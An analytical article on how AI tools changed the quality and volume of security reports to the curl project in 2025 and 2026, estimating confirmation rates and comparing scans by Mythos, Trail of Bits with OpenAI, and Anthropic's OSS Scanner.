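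The team confirmed about one vulnerability a month in all four periods. The share of reports it confirmed collapsed because the number of other reports grew. Stenberg also considered whether researchers had already found the easy flaws. The steady number of vulnerabilities is some evidence against that, since it should have fallen if easy flaws were running out. But AI tools found several of the later vulnerabilities, so people working without AI may well have been finding fewer.

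If 5% of the 181 reports in 2025 were confirmed as vulnerabilities, the team accepted about nine and rejected 172, or about 19 for each one accepted. At the old rate of 15%, it rejected between five and six for each one accepted. At FOSDEM, Stenberg put the current odds at one in 20 or 30, which would mean up to 29 rejections for each vulnerability. The rejected reports include those the team judged "just a bug", so not all of the work on them was wasted.

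These rates cover only reports submitted through HackerOne. In the week to 20 December, none of the twelve HackerOne submissions revealed a vulnerability, but Stenberg (2025) also mentioned a stream of good reports, some of which came by email. Over the three weeks to 27 December, the team received 27 reports through HackerOne and confirmed two.

January 2026 began no better. Stenberg (2026) wrote on 16 January that the team had received seven reports within sixteen hours at the start of that week. Some identified what he called "true and proper bugs", but the team spent a good while on the reports before concluding that none described a vulnerability.

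## How many of the 2026 reports are valid?

By April 2026, Stenberg was instead complaining that good reports were arriving faster than the team could comfortably handle. On 3 April, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that the "AI slop tsunami" had become a plain tsunami of security reports, many of them really good. According to *New problem*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, Stenberg went further on LinkedIn, writing that slop reports had disappeared over the last few months. People had used AI for almost all of the good reports that replaced them.

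The reports probably improved more recently than "the last few months" suggests, since those from mid-January were still poor. In his 22 April blog post, *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg dated the change to 1 March, when curl returned to HackerOne. In May he was less sure, writing "maybe at some point in March 2026". Too few reports arrived in February to date the improvement much more precisely.

In the April post, Stenberg put the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15–16%, the same as in 2024 or slightly higher. Many more reports than before identified a real bug that wasn't a vulnerability, though he had not yet given a figure for these.

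Stenberg still held this view six months later. In *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), he answered opponents of AI who tell him to disregard anything made with it. He wrote that slop had practically disappeared since the spring and that the reports were typically accurate, though much too wordy. He added that all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent, and that ignoring a real vulnerability because an AI found it would leave curl's users exposed.

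He bases that on the language, length and detail of the reports, because reporters rarely mention their tools. An AI may have found the flaw in some cases and only written the text in others. If nearly all reports involve AI, the confirmed rate for all reports is roughly the rate for AI-assisted ones, so nobody has to guess which reports to count, as Stenberg had to in 2025. But there are then hardly any reports made without AI to compare them with.

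### What 100 reports contain

In 2026, the most common kind of report described a real defect in curl but wrongly claimed that an attacker could use it to harm someone.

In a post of 18 November, Stenberg wrote that earlier in the year about 43% of reports had turned out to be just bugs. Combined with the confirmed rate from April, this means that out of 100 reports, about 15 describe a vulnerability, 43 describe a bug that isn't a vulnerability, and 42 describe neither. About 58 therefore identify a real defect, but 85 wrongly claim a vulnerability.

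The table compares this with the bounty's first six years. The monthly columns are based on assumed rates of seven reports a month in those years and thirty a month in 2026.

| Verdict | Per 100 reports, 2019–2025 | Per 100 reports, 2026 | Per month, 2019–2025 | Per month, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 15 | 15 | 1 | 4 to 5 |
| Just a bug | 20 | 43 | 1 to 2 | 13 |
| Neither | 65 | 42 | 5 | 13 |

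The confirmed rate in 2026 was about three times the 5% of 2025, but it had only returned to its old level. The share of reports that found a bug but not a vulnerability had more than doubled. In the first six years, 43% of the reports that found a real defect had found a vulnerability, compared with about a quarter in 2026. One possible reason is that AI tools find many small bugs that people searching by hand would never have bothered with. Reporters may also have become quicker to call a bug a vulnerability, and the percentages fit either explanation.

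The table also shows why better reports didn't reduce the work. The share of reports that identify neither a vulnerability nor a bug has fallen by a third, but the number of such reports has risen from about five a month to about thirteen.

If Stenberg is right that slop has practically gone, few of these reports can be slop. In his weekly email of 11 April, he wrote that several recent reports had come down to unclear documentation. The team had received seven reports that week and confirmed one. When the documentation is unclear, a reporter may have understood the code but expected it to do something else.

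The rejected reports probably include duplicates too. The second person to report a real flaw may describe it as accurately as the first, but the second report doesn't add to the count of vulnerabilities. More than 58 of the 100 reports may therefore describe the code correctly, which would explain why Stenberg calls them "typically accurate" even though the team rejects 42% of them outright.

### Checking the confirmed rate

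If 15–16% of the 87 reports that Bloomberg counted by 9 April were valid, they would have contained 13 or 14 vulnerabilities. This estimate is probably a little high, because the rate seems to describe the reports since March, and the January ones were worse.

A rough check against the number of published vulnerabilities makes it plausible that about a dozen came from the first 87 reports. On 26 May, Stenberg wrote that twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release and would bring the year's total to thirty, so the project had already published eighteen. He had expected at least six of those in the 29 April release, which leaves at most twelve for the earlier releases of 2026. Adding the three that were waiting on 11 April gives at most fifteen, some of which must have been reported in late 2025.

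If the April rate covers only the reports between 1 March and 22 April, it is based on perhaps fifty or sixty reports and eight or nine vulnerabilities. With numbers that small, chance could easily move the rate by five percentage points in either direction.

Stenberg has apparently not put a confirmed rate for the whole year in writing. His slides for a talk on 6 October graph the slop rate, the confirmed rate and the share of reports that were just bugs up to September 2026, but the slide text doesn't include the values. He wrote only that the slop rate "stays low".

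The number of valid reports can be estimated from the vulnerabilities waiting for publication at different times of the year. By 26 May, 18 had already been published, and according to Stenberg, another 13 were waiting on 5 June. In his email of 25 September, Stenberg (2026) counted 22 for the October release, and on 5 December he counted 19 for the December release. Each list belongs to a different release, so no vulnerability is counted twice.

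This gives 72 vulnerabilities. Five came from the batch of 45 findings that Anthropic's scanner delivered in November, and the other 67 came from separate submissions. If the team had received 370 to 400 separate submissions by 5 December, it confirmed 17 or 18% of them. With the full range of 293 to 445 submissions, the rate could be from 15% to 23%.

This estimate wrongly includes a few vulnerabilities from late 2025 and perhaps some from other batches, but it also leaves out any that the team confirmed shortly before a release or published in early September. On balance, the confirmed rate for 2026 was probably at least as high as Stenberg's April figure.

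The share of valid reports also varied during the year. The thirteen vulnerabilities waiting on 5 June came from about six weeks of roughly one report a day, so the team seems to have confirmed between a quarter and a third of those reports. In the week to 21 November, Stenberg reported eight new submissions and no vulnerabilities. A single week like that means little, because even at a steady rate of 15%, about one in four weeks with eight reports would contain no vulnerabilities.

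### What the reports get right and wrong

The biggest improvement in the reports is that many now include a working reproducer, a small program or set of commands that triggers the fault. A maintainer can run a good reproducer and watch curl fail, whereas nobody could run the attack in the invented HTTP/3 report. Stenberg writes that making a reproducer used to be a really complicated part of a reporter's work but now takes a prompt or two.

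The reports also show a better understanding of the code. In his October slides, Stenberg lists what AI tools can do that earlier code analysers could not. They can examine code without building it, so they can check parts of curl written for operating systems the reporter doesn't have. They can also use the programmers' comments, apply the rules of the protocols curl uses, and trace a problem into the libraries curl depends on.

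But many of the defects found with AI are obscure. Stenberg (2026) wrote on 24 April that every new attempt to analyse curl with AI had produced dozens or even hundreds of issues, mostly minor errors in rarely used code and forgotten combinations of options. Users normally report bugs they run into while using curl, but the bugs found with AI are often ones no user has ever encountered. They are real defects, and the team fixes them, but the fixes may not make anyone noticeably safer.

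The reports' main weakness is in judging whether a bug is a security problem. Someone who finds that a function mishandles a certain value still has to work out whether an attacker can supply that value, and whether doing so would let the attacker do anything they couldn't already do. The answer often depends on how applications use libcurl, which curl's code alone can't fully show. Stenberg's slides describe the reports as polished and professional but often wrong about security. He adds in his October post that the AIs are bad at judging how severe a vulnerability is.

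He doesn't think this problem is specific to AI, since human reporters have it too. The bounty's old confirmation rate of 15% supports his view.

The AI reports are also too long. Stenberg writes that, even for simple problems, every report now runs to hundreds of lines and often repeats its explanation several times. A commenter on his 26 May post, who had worked on the Linux kernel's rules for AI-assisted reports, complained that reports list catastrophic consequences in a convincing tone, then give four or five levels of conditions that must hold before any of them can happen. A maintainer who reads the alarming part first will find it hard to put the report aside for later.

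Stenberg would like reporters to start with a short paragraph in their own words and put the AI's full text below it. In its disclosure policy, the curl project now asks people to explain problems "briefly and clearly in your own human voice" and not to paste in massive AI-generated explanations. Stenberg thinks human reports are still easily better in this respect.

Duplicates have become more common because different people run the same tools on the same code. According to Elektroniktidningen, the project can now receive reports of the same flaw several days in a row. Stenberg sees the very detailed duplicates of 2026 as further evidence that the reporters used AI. Two people working by hand might notice the same flaw, but they would be unlikely to describe it in the same way and at the same length.

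Stenberg complained in April that very few reporters supply a fix or help to correct the problem, and he wrote in his October slides that reports still rarely contain fixes. AI tools can write them, since the same slides list patches and test cases among the tools' output, but some reporters may not ask for a fix or may not trust themselves to judge whether it is right. A bad fix would also take up the team's time. Most of the patches that came with the scanner's findings in November still needed more work, though a few were almost exactly what the team needed.

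### The line between a bug and a vulnerability

All these percentages depend on verdicts by the curl security team, which grades reports about its own software. The team has reasons to err in either direction. Each confirmed vulnerability means an advisory, a CVE and more work on the release, so an overloaded team might call a doubtful case just a bug. But curl's reputation depends on taking vulnerabilities seriously, and some of its maintainers sell support to customers who pay for secure releases.

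A borderline report can be judged either a vulnerability or just a bug. On Friday 17 April, the team confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release, then decided it was just a bug. The next day, Stenberg said six were waiting, "for now". Each release has so few vulnerabilities that two or three such verdicts would visibly change the confirmed rate.

Since late October, outsiders have been able to follow these decisions for the less serious reports. Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, explained that anyone may comment on a report on GitHub and the team may reassess it if someone makes a convincing objection. The label NONE covers reports with no security risk and those whose risk the team considers too small for LOW, so "just a bug" can include a flaw with a slight effect on security.

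In autumn 2026 the team decided to tighten its criteria for what counts as a vulnerability. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced on 20 October that he personally aimed to decline more claimed vulnerabilities if they don't hurt any users or existing applications. His examples were strange sequences and combinations of options that AI models try until something unexpected happens. Nobody is likely to use some of these in a real program, and others fail every time, so a developer would notice the problem at once. In November Stenberg confirmed that the project had decided to gradually raise the requirements for LOW severity.

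The team can't raise them as far as it likes. It had discussed dismissing all LOW problems, but the CVE system has an appeals process, so if curl refuses to assign a CVE to a real vulnerability, someone else will.

A stricter standard lowers the confirmed rate even if the reports stay the same. Suppose the team would once have confirmed 15 of 100 reports as vulnerabilities and classed 43 as ordinary bugs. If it now classes five of those 15 as ordinary bugs too, the confirmed rate falls from 15% to 10%, but the two categories still add up to 58%. Their sum is therefore a better measure of whether reporters find real defects. In the November batch, for example, the team confirmed 11% of the findings as vulnerabilities, but about 91% pointed to a real defect.

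Even the sum depends on which findings people submit as security reports. In September, Aisle sent curl a list of 160 problems it had found while searching for vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote that Aisle explicitly did not present them as vulnerabilities, and the team considered most of them genuine bugs. Aisle sent them separately, so the 43% presumably doesn't include them.

If Aisle had submitted each of the 160 as a security report, curl would have received about 40 more reports for every 100 it got in 2026. Assuming all 160 were real bugs, the share of reports that were just bugs would have risen from 43% to about 59%, and the confirmed rate would have fallen from 15% to about 11%. The security reports also exclude the AI-found problems that other people reported as ordinary bugs in November.

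## Why did the quality change within months?

When Stenberg shared *High-Quality Chaos* on Mastodon, a reader asked what curl had changed, since the post didn't explain why the reports had improved in a single month. Posting as bagder (2026), Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

curl had in fact stopped paying for reports on 1 February and moved its intake to GitHub for a month. Either change could have put off careless reporters. It's also possible that different people had started sending reports.

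Stenberg explained on LinkedIn why he credited the tools, and Elektroniktidningen reported his reasons. He said that HackerOne had done basically nothing new that could explain the change, and that countless other projects, many of them not on HackerOne, had seen the same thing. The maintainers of glibc, a basic library of most Linux systems, and of the text editor Vim were among those who agreed. A decision at curl can't have improved the reports that glibc receives, so the change must have had a wider cause. But the end of the bounty could still explain much of the improvement at curl itself.

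### What the end of the bounty can explain

The loss of bad reports after the bounty ended can't fully explain the change, because curl also began receiving more reports of real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the team confirmed about nine of 181 reports. Without 121 of the unconfirmed ones, the confirmed rate would have been 15%, which matches the old rate. But curl would then have received five reports a month, and less than one a month would have described a real vulnerability. In spring 2026 it received about thirty reports a month, of which four or five did.

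The mismatch is larger if ordinary bugs count too. About 58% of reports in 2026 identified a real defect, or roughly 17 a month. In 2025, curl received about 15 reports a month in total, right or wrong.

The end of the bounty is a better explanation for the disappearance of slop, which was gradual. On 4 February Stenberg posted that early data suggested ending the bounty might not make much difference. By 12 February he had seen slop in the new GitHub inbox. On 13 March he said only that slop "may" have dropped, though no reporter had complained about the missing reward. A week later, Stenberg (2026) wrote that obvious slop was less frequent than before the bounty ended, and by 18 April he considered it gone.

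The end of payments could explain a decline over eleven weeks, because people hoping for money would have needed some time to hear that payments had stopped. Improving tools could explain it just as well, because a careless person who asks a better model to find a flaw may get a real one.

Slop didn't depend on a bounty either. At FOSDEM, an audience member told Stenberg that slop reports had risen by 600% at a project that had never paid for reports. Stenberg had already warned in July 2025 that ending payments might not stop the many reporters who seemed to believe they were helping.

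### The month on GitHub

Moving between platforms seems to have mainly affected the number of reports. Twenty arrived in the first half of January. Stenberg (2026) wrote on 27 February that eight arrived during the month on GitHub, and that the team confirmed one of them. New reports came in as soon as HackerOne reopened, as if people had been waiting for it.

In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) wondered whether the people who sent slop just hadn't found the new address yet, and whether going back to HackerOne would bring them back. The move mostly didn't have that effect. Reports came in again at six or more a week, but slop stayed below its old level. HackerOne can't have been the reason for the better quality, since the poor reports of January had come through it too.

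### Real findings in the middle of the slop

If the tools caused the change in quality, people with the best tools should have sent some accurate AI reports well before March 2026, and they did send several.

In August 2025, Big Sleep reported a cookie flaw in curl. It was the first accurate report the project had received from someone who seemed to have used AI, and it came three months after Stenberg wrote that he had never seen one. In mid-September, the security researcher Joshua Rogers reported a memory error in curl's support for Kerberos logins over FTP, an old file transfer protocol. The error was real, but the surrounding code was so broken that nobody could reach the flaw, and the project removed the feature.

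Stenberg (2025) reports in *A new breed of analyzers* that Rogers then sent a list of more than 200 suspected problems, followed by another 47 and then 158 more. Stanislav Fort of Aisle reported a real vulnerability on 23 September, then about twenty suspected problems. By 10 October the two men had sent over 400, and remarkably few were completely wrong. In his first reaction to Rogers's list, quoted by Willison, Stenberg called some of the findings "truly awesome" and said he had already made 22 fixes.

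Rogers writes in *Retrospective* that about 98% of the bugs curl fixed from these lists came from a single product, ZeroPath. He cites Stenberg's estimate that around 20% of ZeroPath's findings were false alarms. The curl team made about fifty fixes from the first list, roughly a quarter of its items. If the 20% also applies to that list, more than half of the items were accurate but, in the team's view, not worth fixing.

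Rogers said on the podcast Open Source Security (2025) that he had done nothing technologically interesting and had just run start-ups' products on open source software. Finding the products was harder than running them, because his Google searches mostly turned up junk, hobby projects and academic papers.

The AI tools also varied widely. Rogers tested them on deliberately vulnerable programs in *Hacking with AI SASTs*, a review of tools that look for flaws in source code. ZeroPath found practically all the flaws. Corgea found 80%, but about half of what it reported was wrong. Almost all of Amplify's reports were false alarms. In August 2025, teams had also run their own AI tools on curl in a competition held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. After much checking, Stenberg wrote in December that they had found no real problems in curl. The organisers had planted artificial flaws,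 so the teams may have built their tools to find those.

Rogers and Fort sent most of their findings as private lists, which is one reason curl's HackerOne figures for 2025 look so bad. In the week to 13 December, both good and bad AI reports arrived on HackerOne. Of six reports, two were clearly slop, and one described a real flaw that became the third vulnerability waiting for the January release. People had found all three vulnerabilities with AI tools. In the same month, Stenberg complained on Mastodon that the number of reports was rising sharply while their quality was falling sharply.

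By the autumn of 2025, people could already use AI to find real flaws in curl, at least if they chose the right product. Most of the people sending reports to curl on HackerOne evidently hadn't chosen one that could.

### How the newer tools work

Stenberg was surprised that ZeroPath could find 200 new suspected problems, because the curl project was already running several code analysers all the time and fixing everything they reported. Those analysers look for a predefined list of mistakes. Rogers compares them to spell-checkers and the AI tools to grammar checkers, which use the context to decide whether something is wrong.

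The companies mostly keep their methods private, but Rogers inferred a likely sequence from the tools' output and a description ZeroPath had published. In that sequence, the tool indexes the code, maps its structure and tries to identify the program's purpose. Knowing the purpose prevents some mistaken reports, such as one that calls a program vulnerable because it forwards web requests when it was built to do that.

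Next, the tool looks for suspicious places in the code. It may run conventional searches, set so loosely that they produce many false alarms, or ask the model about one function or file at a time. Asking a model to find any vulnerabilities in a few hundred thousand lines at once isn't useful. The tool then traces each suspicious place through the rest of the code, checking what other functions do and where the values come from. Finally, it discards the harmless ones, such as those that nobody can reach or that other code guards against, and tries to merge duplicates.

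Three of the findings in curl illustrate what this makes possible:

- A comment in the login code stated that the next line removed a login method from a list. In fact the line flipped the method's setting, so a method that was off would be switched on.
- The standard for sending email lets a server announce its support for encryption in capital or small letters. curl recognised only capitals, so its connection to a server that used small letters could stay unencrypted.
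- In some of the Kerberos code, curl called a function from an outside library to unpack a message, but didn't release the memory afterwards if the message had the wrong length. A malicious server could repeat this to make curl use more and more memory. The mistake had been there for over a decade.

An older analyser would have had trouble with the first two, because the code is legal C and is only wrong when compared with the comment or the standard. Relying on comments can also mislead the AI tools, since some comments are out of date. ZeroPath also often misread macros, the abbreviations that C programmers define for pieces of code.

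Report quality depended a lot on what the user asked the AI to do. Rogers had the most success asking it to find all serious bugs, even those that weren't vulnerabilities, and to report any place where the code didn't do what the programmer seemed to have intended. The person who accidentally sent curl a prompt in 2025 had instead asked for something that sounded alarming.

Rogers also checked ZeroPath's findings. He gave ChatGPT a finding and the source code, asked whether the finding was valid, and could then have it write a script that triggered the bug. Somebody who just asks a chatbot for a flaw in curl skips these checks. The chatbot may not have the current code, and it doesn't have to test its answer. The invented HTTP/3 report included a fake debugger session. A model that can build curl and run a real debugger can check whether the crash happens and drop the claim if it doesn't.

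### What models could do by February 2026

By early 2026 a general model could do much of this without a specialised product around it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), Anthropic's staff had given the model Python, debuggers and fuzzers but no specific instructions. It found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open source code, and people validated every one.

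Schneier (2026), in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting*, quotes Anthropic's description of how Opus 4.6 found bugs. Unlike a fuzzer, it read the code, looking at past fixes to find similar bugs that nobody had dealt with, or working out exactly which input would break a piece of logic. Some of curl's best bounty hunters had similarly started from old flaws.

Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher whom Willison (2026) quoted, thought finding vulnerabilities might be the software problem best suited to language models. His reasons included the huge number of publicly known patterns and the fact that tools give feedback on each attempt, which shows whether the model is making progress.

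Some commenters on Schneier's blog were unimpressed, and one argued that finding new instances of known mistakes requires no real reasoning. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, agrees that AI tools had found only familiar kinds of error in curl, though more of them than any other tools had. This makes little difference to curl, because the team has to deal with a familiar kind of memory error just as it would with a new one.

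*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the same model, Opus 4.6, in more detail. The researchers noticed in late 2025 that its predecessor could solve nearly all the tasks in a standard test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, so they moved on to Firefox. After twenty minutes, Opus 4.6 reported a place where Firefox kept using memory it had already released. While the researchers were checking and submitting that flaw, the model found fifty more inputs that made Firefox crash.

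Over two weeks the model found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, rated high-severity. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, so about one in five described a vulnerability, close to the rate at curl. Mozilla had asked for all the findings in bulk, including crashes that might not matter for security, so this share doesn't measure how well the model could tell vulnerabilities from other bugs.

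Ben Asher and colleagues attribute part of the success to what they call task verifiers, tools that let the model check whether it has achieved its goal. If the goal is to crash a program, a computer can check the result in moments, but it's much harder to check automatically whether the crash matters for security.

Better tools should help most with finding defects that can be verified, and this matches what happened at curl. The reports got much better at identifying real defects, but of the reports that found one, a larger share than before wrongly called it a vulnerability. If the only change had been that people who exaggerated for money left, that share should have fallen. Some temptation to exaggerate remained, though, because a published CVE still brings the finder credit.

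The timing also fits. The reports curl received were still poor in mid-January, Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, and the reports had improved by sometime in March. This doesn't prove that people were using Opus 4.6, since reporters rarely name their tools and other companies were also selling AI scanners. In his email of 8 May, Stenberg (2026) credited how good AI and the code analysis tools built on it had become, rather than any single model.

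### Better tools, or more people using them

More people using the tools of 2025 would also have produced more real findings, at least for a while. But the team had already fixed many of the bugs those tools could find. On 13 March Stenberg thought that Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had reported most of what they could find in the existing code. He expected life to return slowly to normal, as it had after earlier waves of new tools.

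The supply of new issues didn't dwindle. A week later he turned one AI analyser up to its maximum and got almost a hundred more, and valid reports kept coming in through the spring. This may be partly because these tools give different results each time, so another run can find something the last one missed. But the supply would probably have dwindled if the tools, or the way people used them, hadn't improved.

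The price of AI may also matter. After several days without a report in late April, Stenberg wondered, not very seriously, whether the jokes about AI having become more expensive were partly true.

The people sending reports probably changed too, partly because the tools improved. In May, Stenberg wrote that security researchers were now using AI extensively and effectively, and that anyone with time and a willingness to experiment could find security problems. Better tools give experts more reason to examine curl, and they help people who could never have found a flaw on their own to find one. The detailed duplicate reports are easier to explain by similar tools than by an influx of experts.

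Since curl publishes its reports, someone could check whether the accounts that sent slop in 2025 sent good reports in 2026. If they did, better tools would be the likely reason. If they disappeared, the loss of the reward would look more important, but the answer would be uncertain because people can easily open new accounts.

The best test of the money's effect would be a project that kept paying for reports through the spring and published its confirmed rate. Stenberg (2026) noted on 11 April that the Internet Bug Bounty, which used to set curl's rewards, paused its payouts slightly later than curl did. Other projects it covered could apparently still offer money after curl had stopped. If their reports improved just as much during that time, ending the bounty wasn't necessary for the improvement. More than twenty projects told Stenberg that they too were getting more reports of decent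 quality, but he called his poll totally unscientific, and the list he published from it has no figures or record of which projects paid.

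## How often are AI tools right when every finding is checked?

The confirmed rate for incoming reports depends partly on the people who send them, because someone who runs an AI tool on curl can report only its best findings or all of them. Three times in 2026, the curl team received the results of an AI scan as a single list and judged every item claimed as a vulnerability, which measures the tools more directly. The largest list contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The team found real defects behind 41 of them but accepted only five as vulnerabilities.

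### Three scans of curl

Anthropic's Mythos model attracted much attention in April 2026. Anthropic considered it so good at finding security flaws that it at first let only selected companies use it. The Linux Foundation, which supports open source projects, offered Stenberg access too. He signed a contract but was still waiting weeks later, and eventually someone who already had access ran a scan for him. Stenberg has chosen not to name that person.

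The results arrived on 6 May and covered 178,000 lines of C. A week later Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), published the scan's log as *mythos scan of curl 2026-05-06*. The model first read about 55 files line by line, looking for memory errors, and found no vulnerabilities of that kind. It then sorted curl's 188 published vulnerabilities into eight families and searched for the same mistakes in places the old fixes hadn't touched. All five vulnerabilities it claimed came from this search or extensions of it.

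One of the five concerned SSH, a protocol for logging in to other machines. libcurl keeps a finished connection open for later transfers to the same server, which should reuse it only if they log in with the same key. According to the log, the code that checks this always compared two empty values and so reported a match. The model tested this on a server that accepted Alice's key but not Bob's, and Bob's transfer went through over Alice's connection.

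The log also sets out five checks that a finding had to pass before it counted as a vulnerability:

- The dangerous value comes from the network, a file or the user.
- No earlier step in the code stops it.
- The variable's type doesn't rule it out.
- The faulty code is part of a normal build, and a running program can reach it.
- The log states the damage concretely.

The curl team spent several hours on the five findings and accepted one as a vulnerability, graded LOW. It judged another to be a bug and the other three to be false positives. Stenberg said those three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions. The model may therefore have been right about what the code does in all five cases, but none of its checks covered what the documentation tells developers to expect.

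The scan also turned up about twenty problems that the model itself classed as ordinary bugs. Stenberg found barely any false positives among those.

The Trail of Bits engineer delivered 22 issues in early June. By 12 June, the team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability, and Stenberg described the rest as unclear documentation, bugs to fix and "a few false positives". The number of confirmed vulnerabilities doesn't seem to have grown much afterwards. Aisle (2026) credits researchers using OpenAI's models with one of the vulnerabilities fixed in curl's 24 June release.

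The engineer's work was apparently part of a joint project with OpenAI. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) lists curl among the first 19 projects its engineers examined, using models that included GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says engineers reviewed every security finding by hand before a maintainer saw it, because the models produce so many false positives. The engineers reproduced the evidence, compared it with the project's documentation, removed duplicates and corrected the severity. If they did all this for curl, a few false alarms still got through.

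Trail of Bits describes an experiment on an unnamed C library, one of the most reviewed in existence, which could well be curl. The engineers told the model to find remotely exploitable bugs, but not how to look for them. The model built a collection of fuzzers instead of reading the source code. This took less than a day, and Trail of Bits estimates that one of its experts would have needed two to three weeks.

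The November batch from Anthropic's OSS Scanner gives the clearest picture, because it is the largest and Stenberg published a full count of the verdicts. The scanner had graded one of its 45 findings MEDIUM and the other 44 LOW. The team accepted five, including the MEDIUM one, which it downgraded to LOW. It judged 36 to be just bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining finding described curl's correct behaviour as a flaw, and the recommended change would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

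The scanner's archive also contained 23 findings that it had classed as ordinary bugs. The team had not assessed those by 18 November.

| Scan in 2026 | Items judged | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Real defects | Confirmed, counting bugs the tool listed separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May | 5 | 1 (20%) | 2 (40%) | 1 of about 25 (4%) |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June | 22 | 1 (5%) | most, but no exact count | 1 of 22 (5%) |
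| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 (11%) | 41 (91%) | 5 of 68 (7%) |

### Why the rates can't rank the tools

Mythos has the highest confirmed rate in the table mainly because it labelled only five of its findings as vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits' 22 issues varied in severity, and the engineer may not have presented them all as vulnerabilities. If the separately listed bugs are also counted, the three rates range from 4% to 7%. The 7% figure is correct only if none of the scanner's 23 ordinary bugs turns out to be a vulnerability.

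Adding the twenty or so ordinary bugs changes the share of real defects even more, raising it for Mythos from 40% to almost 90%, close to the scanner's 91%.

The samples are also small. One confirmed finding out of five is consistent with a long-run confirmation rate of about 1% to 70%, and five out of 45 with a rate of about 4% to 24%.

The rates would be hard to compare even with more findings, because each tool scanned a different version of curl. Stenberg estimates that Aisle, ZeroPath and Codex Security led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the eight to ten months before the Mythos scan. Probably a dozen or more of their findings became published vulnerabilities. The easiest flaws were gone by May, and many of the harder ones by November. A short list of findings can therefore mean either that the tool is weak or that earlier tools had already caught many of the flaws.

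The thresholds for reporting a finding also differed. Mythos set aside anything that failed one of its five checks, and Trail of Bits had people review the findings. The scanner's threshold was evidently lower, since it graded nearly everything it sent as LOW severity. A tool that reports only its most certain findings will usually have a higher confirmed rate, but it will miss more bugs.

Finally, by November the team had become stricter about what counted as a LOW-severity vulnerability, the grade the scanner had given to 44 of its findings. If just six of the 36 findings the team classed as bugs rather than vulnerabilities had met the May standard, the scanner's confirmed rate would have been 24% instead of 11%.

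Stenberg concluded that the scanner's reports were of high quality but that it was "way too eager" to call problems vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical unless they get explicit guidance, but this scanner's severity ratings were fairly modest. Most of its mistakes were in telling mild vulnerabilities from harmless bugs.

In Trail of Bits' experience, the best way to correct severity ratings and reduce false alarms is to give the model the project's own security documentation, including what the project counts as a threat and how it grades flaws. The three false positives from Mythos also suggest that documentation could help, since they described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered.

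### Was the excitement over Mythos just marketing?

On 11 May, Stenberg wrote that the hype around Mythos had so far been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools. He said it might be a little better, and might do much better on other software. Still, he thought any project that had never used a modern AI scanner would probably find a huge number of flaws with one.

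Many people replied that curl was an unusually hard target because so many people and tools had already examined it. The Mythos log contains a similar prediction, that the most heavily used parts of the code were unlikely to yield findings. Stenberg attributed curl's condition to decades of deliberate work but added that it still had security problems.

The next release showed that curl had still contained many undiscovered vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* lists 18 fixed in that release, four MEDIUM and 14 LOW, more than in any earlier curl release. One had been in the code since March 2001. Most of the others were presumably there on 6 May too, because curl's previous release was only a week old. Yet the Mythos scan had led to only one of the 18.

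Some of the missed flaws were in code the scan had covered. Aisle found one place where curl's login code released the same memory twice, and another where its HTTP/2 code could use memory it had already released. The Mythos log lists the login code as clean and records only minor points in the main HTTP/2 file.

So curl's good condition explains only part of the poor yield, and Stenberg's verdict was reasonable on this evidence. But this was one scan with a high threshold, run by someone whose time and budget are unknown, so it doesn't show the most that Mythos could have found.

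SecurityWeek and Aisle credit the Mythos result with prompting the search that produced the record release. They may be partly right. Three days after Stenberg's post, curl received 18 reports in one day. But on average, reports arrived no faster in late May than in April.

On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find the HTTP/2 upload flaw, curl's first vulnerability rated HIGH since October 2023. The team confirmed the flaw within hours, and Stenberg highly recommended the report and its reproducer to his readers.

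Stenberg's judgment in May was about one model "so far", and as far as he knows, Anthropic hasn't disclosed which model the scanner uses, so the find doesn't quite refute what he wrote. Tong's skill may also have mattered a lot. But the find weakens any broader suggestion that Anthropic's tools had nothing special to offer curl. Two months later, the same service produced the 45 mostly trivial findings, and Stenberg wrote that it might be reasonable to reconsider curl's participation if that continued.

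### Aisle's 35 vulnerabilities

Aisle's engineers found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities in roughly a year, more than any other group or individual, according to Stenberg. Harry Sintonen had found 25 through curl's bug bounty by October 2024.

The total agrees with Aisle's own announcements. The company reported five vulnerabilities in autumn 2025, six in the June 2026 release and six in the September one. According to an Aisle customer story, it also reported 18 of the 24 published in October. curl's public vulnerability records credit Joshua Rogers, who now works at Aisle, with at least six of the October flaws, all graded LOW.

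The share of findings confirmed over the whole year can't be calculated, because neither side seems to have published how many findings the team rejected. The 160 problems that Aisle sent separately in September don't count toward that share, since Aisle didn't claim they were vulnerabilities. Sending them separately saved the maintainers an argument over each one. In November, by contrast, OSS Scanner reported 36 findings as vulnerabilities that the team considered just bugs.

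Aisle writes that all of those 160 problems were valid and are now fixed, but in September Stenberg said only that most were valid and that the team was choosing which ones to fix. The team may have accepted more of them later, but Aisle also has an interest in saying that all were valid.

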